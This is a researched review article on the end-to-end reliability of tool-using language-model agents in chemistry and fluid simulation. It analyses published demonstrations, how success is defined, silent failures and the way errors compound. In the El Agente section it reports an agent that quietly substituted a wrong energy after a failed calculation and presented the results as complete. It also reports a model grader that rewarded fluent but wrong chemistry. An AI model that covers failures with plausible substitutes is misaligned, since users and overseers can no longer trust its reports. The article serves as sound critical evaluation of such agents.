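# How reliably tool-using AI agents complete research tasks in chemistry and engineering

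## How tool-using research agents and simulation workflows work

A tool-using research agent is a computer program in which a language model operates other software. The model reads a request in ordinary language, chooses an action such as a literature search or a calculation, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it can answer. Since 2023, chemists and engineers have built such agents to plan syntheses, run quantum-chemistry programs, and simulate the flow of air and water. Users need these agents to have end-to-end reliability, which means regularly turning a request into a correct, checkable result without a person fixing errors along the way.

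In *Foam-Agent 2.0*, Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) judged that agents for computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flowing liquids and gases, still fell well short. They wrote that earlier CFD agents often focused narrowly on the settings of the solver, the program that computes an approximate solution of the physical equations. Those agents neglected complex shapes, the mesh of small cells on which the solver works, and the visualization of results. They compared the design of their own agent to that of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent that planned several syntheses and ran them on a robot. A companion paper on the same system (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) listed ChemCrow among the "successes" of scientific agents, repeated the criticism of earlier CFD agents, and added that the work before a simulation is run often takes the most time.

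Both papers introduce an agent that covers the missing stages, so neither is a neutral survey. The complaint is only about which stages an agent attempts, not whether the finished simulation is correct. Yue and colleagues counted a test case as a success when it ran.

### The agent loop

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, which combines the language model GPT-4 with 18 chemistry tools. The prompt lists each tool's name, purpose and expected input, and requires the model to work in a fixed format of Thought, Action, Action Input and Observation.

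Suppose a chemist asks for the synthesis of an insect repellent. The model writes under Thought that it needs a suitable compound, then writes the name of a search tool under Action and the search terms under Action Input. Text generation pauses while ordinary program code runs the search and pastes the result, that DEET is a common repellent, into the prompt as the Observation. In the next round, the model calls the tool Name2SMILES with the input "DEET" and gets back CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1, the structure of the molecule as a line of text. ReactionPlanner turns that line into a laboratory procedure, ReactionExecute passes the procedure to the robot, and the model writes its final answer.

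The model writes text that names a tool and an input, and the chemistry software does the rest. Bran and colleagues note that the model can reason poorly and give a good tool bad input, or an inaccurate tool can lead it to a wrong conclusion even when its reasoning is sound.

Researchers still use the loop with much newer models. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models in it on chemistry tasks, with one tool call per step and a limit of 10 to 100 calls per task.

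Most agents add software around the base model, called the scaffold. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 120 papers in *Towards Scientific Intelligence* and found four recurring parts: a planner that splits the job into steps, a memory, a set of possible actions, and a verifier that checks intermediate results. In a planner-and-tool architecture, the language model plans the steps and specialised programs carry them out. Foam-Agent divides the work among six roles, each with its own prompt: an architect that lists the files to write, a meshing agent, an input writer, a runner, a reviewer and a visualisation agent.

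Retrieval is one of two of these additions that matter a great deal for simulation. A language model may get the exact syntax of a specialised program wrong, so the scaffold searches a library of worked examples and pastes the closest ones into the prompt. Yue and colleagues built their library from the tutorial cases that come with the simulation software. For each query, their scaffold fetches the ten nearest entries and discards any that are too dissimilar or that fail a check on the solver. Retrieval therefore helps much more with requests that resemble a tutorial than with unusual ones.

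The other addition is a reviewer that reads error messages. The reviewer in *IteraSim RAG* (2026) parses the meshing and solver logs. Whenever it finds a fatal error, it patches the input files and runs the case again, up to ten times. Foam-Agent's reviewer also keeps a record of earlier errors and patches so that it does not repeat failed fixes. ChemCrow uses a simpler version in the laboratory. When the robot's checks return a message such as "not enough solvent", the agent increases the quantity and resubmits the procedure until it passes.

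### One fluid simulation, stage by stage

Suppose an engineer wants the drag coefficient of a round pipe standing in a steady wind. That number is the quantity of interest. Its definition is

C = F / (½ρU²A),

where F is the force of the wind on the pipe, ρ the density of the air, U the wind speed and A the area that the pipe presents to the wind.

The work starts with defining the geometry of the pipe and a box of air around it. The box must be large, because walls too near the pipe squeeze the flow and raise the drag. A meshing program then divides the air into cells. The air speed drops to zero across a thin layer at the pipe's surface, so the cells there must be far thinner than those further out. If the mesh is too coarse, it blurs this layer and changes the computed force.

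Boundary conditions specify what happens at the edges. Air enters through one face at a given speed, leaves through another at a given pressure, and sticks to the surface of the pipe. Each condition must refer to a surface by the name it has in the mesh. The physical models come next: the viscosity of the air, whether its density can change, and usually a turbulence model, a set of extra equations that approximates the effect of eddies too small for the mesh. These choices depend on one another. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *EasyFoam* that a new turbulence model may require different input fields and a different treatment of the walls, and that a new mesh may affect both the boundary conditions and the places where the engineer takes measurements.

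The solver settings include the time step, the formulas that approximate rates of change from cell to cell, and the tolerance at which the iteration may stop. During the run, the solver repeatedly corrects its numbers and logs the residuals, which measure how far the current numbers are from satisfying the equations on that mesh. Small residuals mean that the solver has solved the problem in its input files, but the engineer or agent may still have posed the wrong problem.

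A finished run gives the pressure and velocity in every cell. To get a drag coefficient, another program has to add up pressure and friction over the surface of the pipe, average the force over a suitable stretch of time, and divide by ½ρU²A. A wrong area gives a wrong coefficient with no error message. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways the reported number can fail to reflect the calculation: samples without their time dimension, a file left over from an earlier run, or a condition that changed between two cases under comparison. The paper calls a result usable only if an independent program can recompute it from the raw output. In the last stage, a program such as ParaView draws the flow, and an engineer can often spot a gross mistake in the picture, such as an obstacle in the wrong place.

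Foam-Agent and many of its rivals do all this with OpenFOAM, a free and open-source suite of programs for meshing, solving and post-processing. An OpenFOAM simulation, called a case, is a folder of plain-text files. OpenFOAM's *Case structure* lists three directories in this folder: "system" holds the numerical settings, "constant" holds the mesh and the physical properties, and a directory for the starting time, normally named "0", holds the initial and boundary values of each field. The numerical settings are spread over several files. According to the Swedish training centre ENCCS, controlDict sets the timing and output, fvSchemes the approximation formulas, and fvSolution the iterative solver.

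According to *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a typical case has six or seven configuration files with about 300 to 600 lines in total. That is short for software, but lines in different files depend on one another. Foam-Agent's input writer therefore works in a fixed order, starting with "system", then "constant", then "0", and finally the script that starts the run. Each new prompt includes the earlier files that the next file depends on.

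### The same job in quantum chemistry

A quantum-chemistry program computes how electrons behave in a molecule and uses the result to calculate the molecule's energy, shape or spectrum. The user supplies the molecule's geometry as a list of atoms with their three-dimensional coordinates. The user must also state the charge, which fixes the number of electrons, and the spin multiplicity, which is 2S + 1, where S is the total spin. For most molecules in their lowest state, the multiplicity equals the number of unpaired electrons plus one, so a molecule with no unpaired electrons has multiplicity 1 (a singlet) and one with two unpaired electrons has multiplicity 3 (a triplet).

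The next choice is the method, the approximation that replaces the exact quantum-mechanical equations. A common one is density functional theory (DFT), which works from the density of the electrons. The basis set is the set of mathematical functions the program combines to build the electrons' orbitals. Like a finer mesh, a larger basis set can represent finer detail but takes more computing time. An agent cannot simply look up the right settings. Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026) stress in *El Agente Quntur* that no method and basis set are best for every problem and that different choices can give substantially different results.

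The run is also iterative. The program guesses an arrangement of the electrons, computes the forces it exerts on each electron, derives a new arrangement from those forces, and repeats until the old and new arrangements agree. Chemists then call the result self-consistent and say the calculation has converged. An outer iteration may also move the atoms until the structure settles. Either iteration can stall, or the job can exceed its time limit on the cluster. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues list these among the typical failures that a person would otherwise fix by hand.

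Extraction matters as much here as in the pipe example. A reaction barrier, for example, is the energy difference between two structures, and it is meaningful only if both calculations used compatible settings and started from the right molecules.

### Three questions about a result

Yin and colleagues distinguish three things that are often all called "success": the workflow ran, the solution is numerically sound, and the quantity of interest is right. For the pipe, the workflow ran if the meshing program, the solver and the extraction script all finished. The solution is sound if it is stable and converged, its values stay within physical bounds, and the mesh is of adequate quality. Checking the quantity of interest means comparing the drag coefficient with a reference solution, which is a trusted result from elsewhere, or with a physical constraint that any correct answer must meet.

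The scoring is strict. Each question has a list of mandatory checks for the task at hand, and the answer is yes only if every check passes. Missing evidence counts as "unknown", which is no better than a fail. Write E, N and Q for the three answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Over a set of n tasks,

completion rate = (sum of E) / n

acceptance rate = (sum of E × N × Q) / n.

Suppose eight out of ten cases run to the end, five of those eight are also sound, and two of those five give the right drag. The completion rate is then 80% and the acceptance rate is 20%. Yin and colleagues call the difference between the two rates, here 60 percentage points, the executability–acceptability gap.

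The other two questions matter because an agent can get the quantity of interest right by luck. In one of the tests by Yin and colleagues, their agent met the target for the quantity of interest on 55 tasks, but three of those failed on one of the other questions. An engineer who changed the wind speed and reran one of those three cases would have little reason to trust the new number. Even a case that passes on all three questions is not guaranteed to be physically correct, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, since the checks cover only the problems that somebody thought to look for.

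Published success rates correspond to different questions on this list. Yue and colleagues counted an OpenFOAM case as a success if it ran. For the same kind of case, Somasekharan and colleagues also required the computed field to be close to a reference. According to *CFD Forge* (2026), most of the CFD agents it reviews treat an error-free run as a success and measure accuracy only afterwards, or let a language model or a person judge success.

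### Silent failure

A simulation can run to completion and still give wrong results, because many errors produce no error message. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, illustrate this with the time step of a simulation of moving atoms. Suppose the user asked for 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). A step of 1 femtosecond only wastes computing time. A step of 10 femtoseconds crashes the simulation, so the error is obvious. At 3 femtoseconds the simulation fails silently, finishing and returning plausible data with corrupted thermodynamics.

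Liu and colleagues point out that a DFT calculation with the wrong spin multiplicity can still converge and return a plausible energy. The oxygen molecule, for example, has 16 electrons, two of which are unpaired in its lowest state, so the correct multiplicity is 3. Entering 2 causes an immediate error, because an even number of electrons cannot have that multiplicity. But if an agent enters 1, the right value for most stable organic molecules, it gets no error, and the program can converge and return an energy because the singlet is also a real state of oxygen.

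That energy is far too high. *Implementation of the hybrid exchange-correlation functionals in the SIESTA code* (2026) gives experimental values of 0.98 and 1.63 electronvolts for the gaps between the oxygen molecule's triplet state and two singlet states, and computed values of 1.18 and 1.86. Even the smallest gap is about 23 kilocalories per mole, compared with the usual tolerance of 1 kilocalorie per mole for an accurate energy. The error carries over to any reaction energy that includes the oxygen molecule.

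Even with correct inputs, the iteration can settle on the wrong solution. The 2017 paper *Steering Orbital Optimization out of Local Minima and Saddle Points* concluded that this happens more often than chemists expect. Sotoudeh (2026), in *Detecting False Self-Consistency in Density-Functional Calculations*, tested for it by restarting finished calculations from their own orbitals with an optimiser that seeks lower energies. Of 339 converged calculations on magnetic oxides, 57 (17%) dropped to a lower state by more than the threshold. Cobalt oxide had converged as a metal, 0.79 electronvolts above a state in which it is an insulator. Magnetic oxides are notoriously hard to calculate, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary organic molecules. These calculations involved no language model, but an agent that runs the same software inherits this long-standing risk of silent failure.

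Sotoudeh's restart exposes some silent errors in electronic states, and for oxygen a second run with multiplicity 3 would reveal the lower energy. Park and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about these errors when they hold that silent errors leave no trace in the output and that only inspecting the simulation script can catch them. But a person or part of the scaffold has to request the extra calculation, and a reviewer that responds only to error messages won't do so. In the procedure that Yue and colleagues published for Foam-Agent, a run without errors skips the reviewer and goes straight to visualisation.

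Some newer agents also check the results of calculations that finish without an error. Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, tested an agent that has a separate rule for convergence to an incorrect electronic state. After the program reports convergence, the agent must examine the occupation and character of the orbitals. The agent of Yin and colleagues treats a numerical check that fails or cannot be answered like a crash. It finds the earliest stage at fault, repairs it, and discards every later result that depended on it.

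## What the demonstrations showed

Most of the early evidence that a language model can complete a research task from start to finish came from demonstrations, which are successful runs, or small sets of runs, that a system's developers choose and report. ChemCrow's demonstrations are among the best known in chemistry.

### ChemCrow

Bran and colleagues tested ChemCrow on 14 tasks, such as planning the synthesis of a drug, predicting the product of a reaction, and finding and pricing a molecule similar to paracetamol. They also connected it to RoboRXN, a robotic laboratory at IBM Research that takes instructions over the internet. There the agent made the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts, named after the chemists Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. In one request, the researchers asked only for a catalyst of a certain type that speeds up the Diels–Alder reaction, a standard way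 of building rings of carbon atoms, so the agent had to find a suitable compound before it could plan the synthesis.

All four syntheses worked. Each was a single reaction between two reagents and took 1 to 24 hours. Bran and colleagues identified the products by measuring their masses. For DEET they expected a signal at 192 and found one at 192.14, and the other three matched as closely. A matching mass is good evidence that the right compound formed, but it doesn't show the yield or purity. It also can't distinguish between mirror-image forms of a molecule, which matter for Ricci's and Takemoto's catalysts.

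The agent's most practical contribution was revising procedures until they passed RoboRXN's checks, which a chemist would normally have to do by hand. It then asked the user for permission to start the robot. The checks cover only whether the robot can perform the steps, not whether the chemistry will work. The "success" message that the tool returns to the agent means only that the robot has started.

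Bran and colleagues conceded that a person using the same tools one at a time could probably have obtained the same four compounds. The agent automated the passing of results from one tool to the next.

In a separate demonstration, a person guided ChemCrow through the design of a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular wavelength. The agent cleaned data, trained a statistical model on it, and proposed a molecule that should absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. Chemists made the molecule in two steps and measured its peak absorption at 336 nanometres. Bran and colleagues described this as approximately the desired property. The measurement was 33 nanometres, or 9%, below the prediction, and they had set no tolerance in advance, so a reader can't tell whether to count it as a success. The demonstration produced a new compound, which the four robot syntheses did not.

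### Chemists and a model disagree about the answers

Bran and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 without tools. Four chemists rated both sets of answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. To hide which system wrote each answer, the researchers shuffled the order and had a language model rewrite ChemCrow's answers in the style of an ordinary assistant. The chemists preferred ChemCrow overall, especially on the harder tasks. GPT-4 without tools did better on a few famous molecules whose syntheses it had probably memorised. These included DEET, one of the robot's four successes, so the tools had added little to the plan itself in that case.

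Bran and colleagues prompted a second copy of GPT-4 to mark the answers as a teacher would. Unlike the chemists, it favoured plain GPT-4. Its marks for Takemoto's catalyst show why. ChemCrow proposed a one-step synthesis that the chemists rated highly. Plain GPT-4 proposed a long route that added and removed protecting groups for no reason and did not lead to the target. The grader gave this route the higher mark and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis".

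Bran and colleagues argue convincingly that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to mark the answer, so it rewards text that is fluent and looks complete. They made this worse by instructing the grader to consider only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was correct. The result is a strong argument against letting a model grade chemistry from the text alone, but a much weaker one against using a current model that can compare answers with a reference solution or check the structures with software.

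Human checkers can also miss errors. Bran and colleagues ran one task five times, asking for the products of 1-chloro-4-ethynylbenzene, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond, with each of two catalysts. The prediction tool returned the right structures every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misread the second structure as a molecule with a double bond and explained the wrong mechanism. All five answers also called the first product a "cis" alkene. Bran and colleagues did not flag this error, although the label cannot apply to a molecule with two hydrogen atoms on one end of its double bond.

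### Coscientist and El Agente Q

In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) described Coscientist, a GPT-4 agent that searches the web, reads equipment manuals, runs code and programs laboratory robots. They tested it on six kinds of task. The most demanding was to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, a Suzuki coupling and a Sonogashira coupling, using reagents supplied on a plate. Coscientist looked up the conditions, chose suitable reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program used the wrong name for a function of the heating and shaking unit, which was newer than GPT-4's training data, so the agent consulted the manual and corrected it. A person moved the plates but made none of the decisions. Chemical analysis found the expected product in both mixtures.

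The other tasks had more limitations. Coscientist could identify three coloured solutions from their absorption spectra only after a hint to think about how colours absorb light. In a commercial cloud laboratory, its code for analysing a caffeine sample ran successfully, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. Coscientist did better than a standard optimisation algorithm when searching for the reaction conditions with the best yield, but the yields came from published tables rather than new experiments. Boiko and colleagues called the system a "proof of concept" and described its autonomy as partial.

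By 2025, some developers were repeating their tests and publishing success rates. In *El Agente*, Zou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested El Agente Q, a team of language-model agents that runs quantum-chemistry programs. They gave it six university exercises, including calculating the acidity of acetic acid and the strain in rings of three to eight carbon atoms. Each exercise had two levels of difficulty, and the system attempted each level ten times from a single prompt, for a total of 120 runs. The average success rate was about 88% at both levels.

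Zou and colleagues define the success rate as the percentage of successful runs out of ten, but they report results such as 83%, 88% and 94% for single exercises, which are impossible with ten runs. They marked each run against a rubric and deducted points for missing properties, so the figures are almost certainly average marks. An average mark of 88% could mean anywhere from zero to eight flawless runs out of ten. Their prompts also named the density functional and the basis set, so the agent did not have to make one of the hardest decisions in the job.

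At the second level of the exercise on organic molecules, 49 of 200 reports were missing, although the agent produced them when the user sent a follow-up request. Another failure is harder to notice. When a calculation for the hydride ion (a hydrogen atom with an extra electron) went wrong, the agent did not repeat it and instead used −0.5 hartree, the energy of a neutral hydrogen atom. The ion's energy is about 17 kilocalories per mole lower. The same error enters every reaction in the exercise, so it does not change their ranking, but it makes every individual energy wrong.

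### Fluid simulations from one sentence

MetaOpenFOAM was the first open-source system of this kind in fluid dynamics, according to *SwarmFoam* (2026). Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*MetaOpenFOAM*, 2024) tested it with GPT-4o, running each of eight tasks ten times. A typical task was to simulate the flow in a square cavity whose top wall slides sideways at one metre per second. Overall, 85% of the runs passed. Four tasks passed every time, two passed nine times out of ten, the sliding-wall cavity passed six times, and a cavity with one hot and one cold wall passed four times.

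Chen and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The meshing failed |
| 1 | The mesh was made, but the simulation did not run |
| 2 | The simulation ran but did not converge |
| 3 | The simulation reached its specified end time |
| 4 | It also met all the user's requirements |

A program could assign scores up to 3, but only a person could award a 4, which was the only passing score. This is stricter than counting every completed run as a pass. In one test without access to worked examples, the system was supposed to simulate the flow over a step in a channel but instead simulated a cube of 20 × 20 × 20 cells. The run finished and scored 3, but the human check kept it from passing. That check covered whether the simulation had the setup the user requested. A pass did not require agreement with a reference solution, so it did not establish that a drag force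 or heat flow was accurate.

Small changes to a request could greatly affect the pass rate. Chen and colleagues altered one or two parameters in each task and again found an average pass rate of 85%, which they took as evidence that the system generalises. But the pass rate for flow through a square bend fell from 100% to zero when the request specified 1,000 steps instead of 100, because the longer calculation did not converge. The overall average stayed at 85% only because the average for the other seven tasks rose from 83% to 97%.

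In *OpenFOAMGPT 2.0*, Feng, Xu and Chu (2025) reported a 100% success rate over more than 450 simulations. Their breakdown gives 455 runs.

| Case | Different settings | Repeats of each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fluid in a straight channel | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Two fluids in a straight channel | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| One fluid in a porous material | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Two fluids in a porous material | 5 | 5 | 25 |
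| Air around a motorbike | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| One fluid in a porous material, settings fixed | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| One fluid in a porous material, pressure varied | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The 455 runs cover five types of case and at most 129 different settings, 100 of which differ from one another only in pressure. One type, a single fluid in a porous material, accounts for 280 of the runs. Feng and colleagues set the language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its text, to zero, so the model gives nearly the same output each time it receives the same input. Most of the repeats therefore test whether the software is consistent, and very few test whether it can handle a new problem. The team also supplied the finished mesh for the motorbike, the hardest shape in the set.

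Feng and colleagues never define success, but they describe an error-correcting loop that rewrites the input files until the simulation succeeds, which suggests that success meant a run without errors. For the simplest case, they compared the velocity profile with the exact mathematical solution and found excellent agreement, but they report no such comparison for the drag on the motorbike. The paper is good evidence that an agent can repeat and vary a familiar calculation hundreds of times without making it fail, which is useful because engineers often need such series. Its results give little support to the "zero-tolerance" reliability that Feng and colleagues claim.

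### Why these runs succeeded

Many of the successful tasks needed only a few steps. ChemCrow's work on DEET, for example, was a short chain of tool calls that ended in a single reaction. El Agente Q also scored well on longer exercises, which averaged 64.5 actions each, largely because it could recover from its mistakes.

Specialised software also handled the tasks that language models did worst. GPT-4 in 2023 could not reliably turn a chemical name into a structure, but ChemCrow's tool looks the name up in a database and returns the stored structure. A quantum-chemistry program or a flow solver does its arithmetic correctly even when the language model is bad at arithmetic. The synthesis planner is an exception because it is itself a trained model and can be wrong.

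The platforms helped by rejecting bad input. RoboRXN rejected impossible procedures, and the quantum-chemistry program ORCA stopped when El Agente Q used keywords that do not exist, such as DOSINGLET. Each rejection let the agent try again, which can have a very large effect. When Chen and colleagues removed MetaOpenFOAM's reviewer, the pass rate fell from 85% to 27.5%. The platforms did not reject Coscientist's air bubble or El Agente Q's substitute energy, and neither agent corrected them.

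The tasks were also close to examples that the systems already had. All four compounds that ChemCrow made with a robot were already known. Zou and colleagues took one of their two larger case studies from a YouTube tutorial, and for the other they pasted a published procedure into the prompt. The overlap is closest in MetaOpenFOAM. Chen and colleagues made its eight tasks by modifying OpenFOAM tutorials, and the system searches a library of those same tutorials for examples. Without the library, it passed none of the tasks. For the sliding-wall cavity, the search wrongly picked a case about liquid sloshing in a cylinder as the closest match, and the pass rate was 60%. Rival developers later measured a lower overall pass rate for MetaOpenFOAM on a wider set of cases.

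Finally, the developers chose the tasks. This need not be dishonest, since people who build a tool know what it can do and naturally think of tasks that suit it. Bran and colleagues list "implicit bias in task selection" as a weakness of their evaluation, and Feng and colleagues note that their 100% applies to "well-formulated user queries". The practice is widespread. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI in catalysis, describes most studies of language models in that field as proof-of-concept demonstrations with constrained tasks, curated tools and substantial human oversight.

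### How much four successes can prove

Suppose an agent succeeds on a fraction p of some large class of tasks, and someone tests it on n tasks drawn independently from that class. The chance that it succeeds on all n is pⁿ. To find the lowest success rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

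An agent that succeeds on only 47% of such tasks would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing all four of ChemCrow's syntheses (0.05^(1/4) = 0.47). For Coscientist's two couplings, the corresponding success rate is 22% (0.05^(1/2) = 0.22). These figures are lower limits, and the true rates may be far higher, but there are too few results to distinguish an excellent agent from a mediocre one.

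The calculation is also valid only if every run was published. Bran and colleagues report no failed syntheses. A single unreported failure would make the result four successes out of five and reduce the lower limit from 47% to 34%.

With 455 independent successes, the limit would be 99.3%, which looks close to a guarantee. But the runs of Feng and colleagues are not independent. If an agent can set up the flow through a porous material at a pressure of 5 pascals, it will almost certainly manage 5.1 pascals as well. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a set of related runs is worth:

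effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of runs in each group of related runs and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group. If r is 0, every run counts in full. If r is 1, each group counts as one trial. Treating the 455 runs as five equal groups of 91 for simplicity, a correlation of 0.5 leaves about ten effective trials and a lower limit of 74%. A correlation of 1 leaves five trials and a limit of 55%. Since no run failed, the data cannot show which correlation is right.

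Some of Chen and colleagues' runs failed, so their results do allow an estimate of the standard error of the 85% average. It would be 4 percentage points if all 80 runs were independent. It is 8 points when calculated from the pass rates of the eight tasks, because those rates vary widely, from 40% to 100%. Reducing it would take more tasks, since more repeats of the same eight would barely help.

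These limits apply only to the kind of task the developers drew their examples from, and no formula corrects for that choice. If they drew mostly on tutorials, the limits apply only to tutorials.

### The developers' case for demonstrations

Developers can fairly reply that they were testing whether an AI agent could do this work at all, not how reliably. Carnegie Mellon University, where Boiko and colleagues built Coscientist, announced that a "non-organic intelligent system" had designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment for the first time. One genuine example is enough to show that something is possible. The syntheses by ChemCrow and Coscientist showed that a model trained on text could get a usable product out of a laboratory robot, which people could reasonably doubt before 2023.

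A demonstration also requires developers to connect all the parts, which reveals problems that separate tests would miss. Finding these problems helps developers learn which parts the system needs, and until they know that, a failure rate is of little help. Boiko and colleagues learned that searching the manuals was critical for controlling the heating and shaking unit. Zou and colleagues found that their agent completed calculations but then failed to report them, and concluded that it needed a separate module for the final analysis.

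Chemistry World found that the teams building such agents all want to open computational chemistry to non-specialists. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who co-directs the laboratory behind El Agente, told the magazine about the opposing forces of "elitism and democratisation". Showing that an agent can complete a task is not enough for this aim, because an expert who sees an energy of −0.5 hartree for a hydride ion may recognise the mistake, but a newcomer probably won't. Zou and colleagues let users export a full record of the agent's actions, but checking it takes much of the same expertise.

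The El Agente group has since changed its approach. *What Quantum Chemistry Teaches Us About Building Research Agents* argues against building agents as collections of task-specific workflows, and Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues tested the successor, El Agente Quntur, on 17 exercises that range up to research level. The group's latest demonstration, *El Agente en acción* (2026), combines several specialised agents to predict how to lengthen the lifetimes of molecular quantum bits. The developers had first tested each agent on problems with known answers. The agent for quantum simulation averaged between 97 and 100 points out of 100 on five tasks with ten runs each, and the agent for solids scored 97.9% on seven exercises. The agents earned these scores separately, but the new prediction depends on several of them being right in the same run.

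## Why steps that usually work can still fail as a chain

A research task succeeds only if all its necessary steps succeed, so the whole task can fail often even when each step usually works. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and no step affects the others, then

chance that the whole task succeeds = pⁿ.

The drag calculation for the pipe could easily have ten steps, from drawing the geometry to averaging the force. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time gets all ten right in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To raise that to 90%, it needs to get each step right about 99% of the time.

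Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

number of steps = ln s / ln p.

| Success at each step | Longest task at 50% overall | Longest task at 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 105 steps |

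Reducing the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% makes the longest task an agent can complete about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

### Noticing and repairing errors

The product rule assumes that a single error ruins the task, but an agent can sometimes fix its mistakes. Let d be the chance that it notices an error and r the chance that it then repairs it. A step now ends well if the first attempt was right, or if it was wrong and the agent caught and fixed it:

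effective step success = p + (1 − p)dr.

For ten steps with p = 0.90 and r = 0.8, the results are:

| Chance of noticing an error (d) | Effective step success | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 90% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 75% |

Getting better at repairing errors helps an agent little if it rarely notices them. When it notices one in five (d = 0.2), even perfect repair (r = 1) raises the success rate only from 42% to 43%. An agent that makes fewer errors can also fail more often than one that makes more, if it misses most of them. Halving the number of errors while d stays at 0.2 raises the success rate to 65%, but an agent that makes the original number of errors and notices nine in ten succeeds 75% of the time.

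In a simulation, the probability of detecting an error, d, depends heavily on the type of error. It is close to 1 for a crash but, without an extra check, close to 0 for a wrong reference area or spin multiplicity. Suppose 30% of an agent's errors produce no error message, and its reviewer responds only to error messages. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.90, the agent completes at most 74% of ten-step tasks correctly (0.97¹⁰), even if every error that produces a message is repaired.

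*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) came close to measuring d for general office tasks. Six language models worked through 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, while added software inserted one fault per run. Some faults produced an error message. Others replaced a correct result with a plausible wrong one, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. With these rates, the example above gives 76% and 58% for the whole task.

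The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked correctly, so some of the apparent detections may have been luck. The formula also leaves out the errors that false alarms can cause. If a needless repair breaks a correct step one time in ten, the 58% falls to 45%.

Telling Kraishan's agents to check whether each result was what they expected did not help. They noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The rate is probably lower in quantum chemistry, where wrong values are harder to recognize. Kraishan's agents could sometimes spot a contradiction, such as more fuel than the tank could hold, but an energy calculated for oxygen in the wrong electronic state contains no such obvious contradiction.

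### Errors that depend on one another

Real steps are not independent, and an error in one can lower p for the steps that follow. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add the number for one new word to a running total each turn. The task needed no planning, and most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in this test had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts. The researchers then varied the share of wrong answers in the history, and models were less accurate at turn 100 when that share was higher. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents.

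Dependence between steps can also raise the success rate. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of its tasks and 90% of steps right in the other half. Its average is 95% per step, for which the product rule gives a 60% success rate on ten-step tasks. The agent actually completes 67%, because its errors all fall in the harder half.

This makes data on task length hard to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need fitted the results on a set of research-engineering tasks. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis because a reanalysis had found that the risk per minute declines. The newer model is

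chance of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k),

where t is the length of the task in human working time and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A constant risk means k = 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For an agent with T = 2 hours, the longest task it can complete 99% of the time takes a human about 1.7 minutes if k = 1, but only 6 seconds if k = 0.6. Ord adds that another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a length 20 times greater than the newer model does, so nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability. The data also compare different tasks and do not record when each attempt went wrong. The apparent decline in risk may simply reflect the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

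Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, concluded the opposite, that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The average success rate fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. For one model, Qwen3 30B, they predicted a success rate of 33% on tasks about four times as long as the short ones and observed 22%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted, so the evidence for a faster decline is weak. Human working time is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes, since some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

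### Early errors, late repairs and harmless mistakes

An early error can invalidate every later step that depends on it, as when an agent meshes the wrong shape and then simulates it correctly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In the runs where they could measure its timing, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the end, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. These figures don't estimate d or r for all runs, because an agent that repaired its only error would usually have succeeded, and the sample includes only failed runs.

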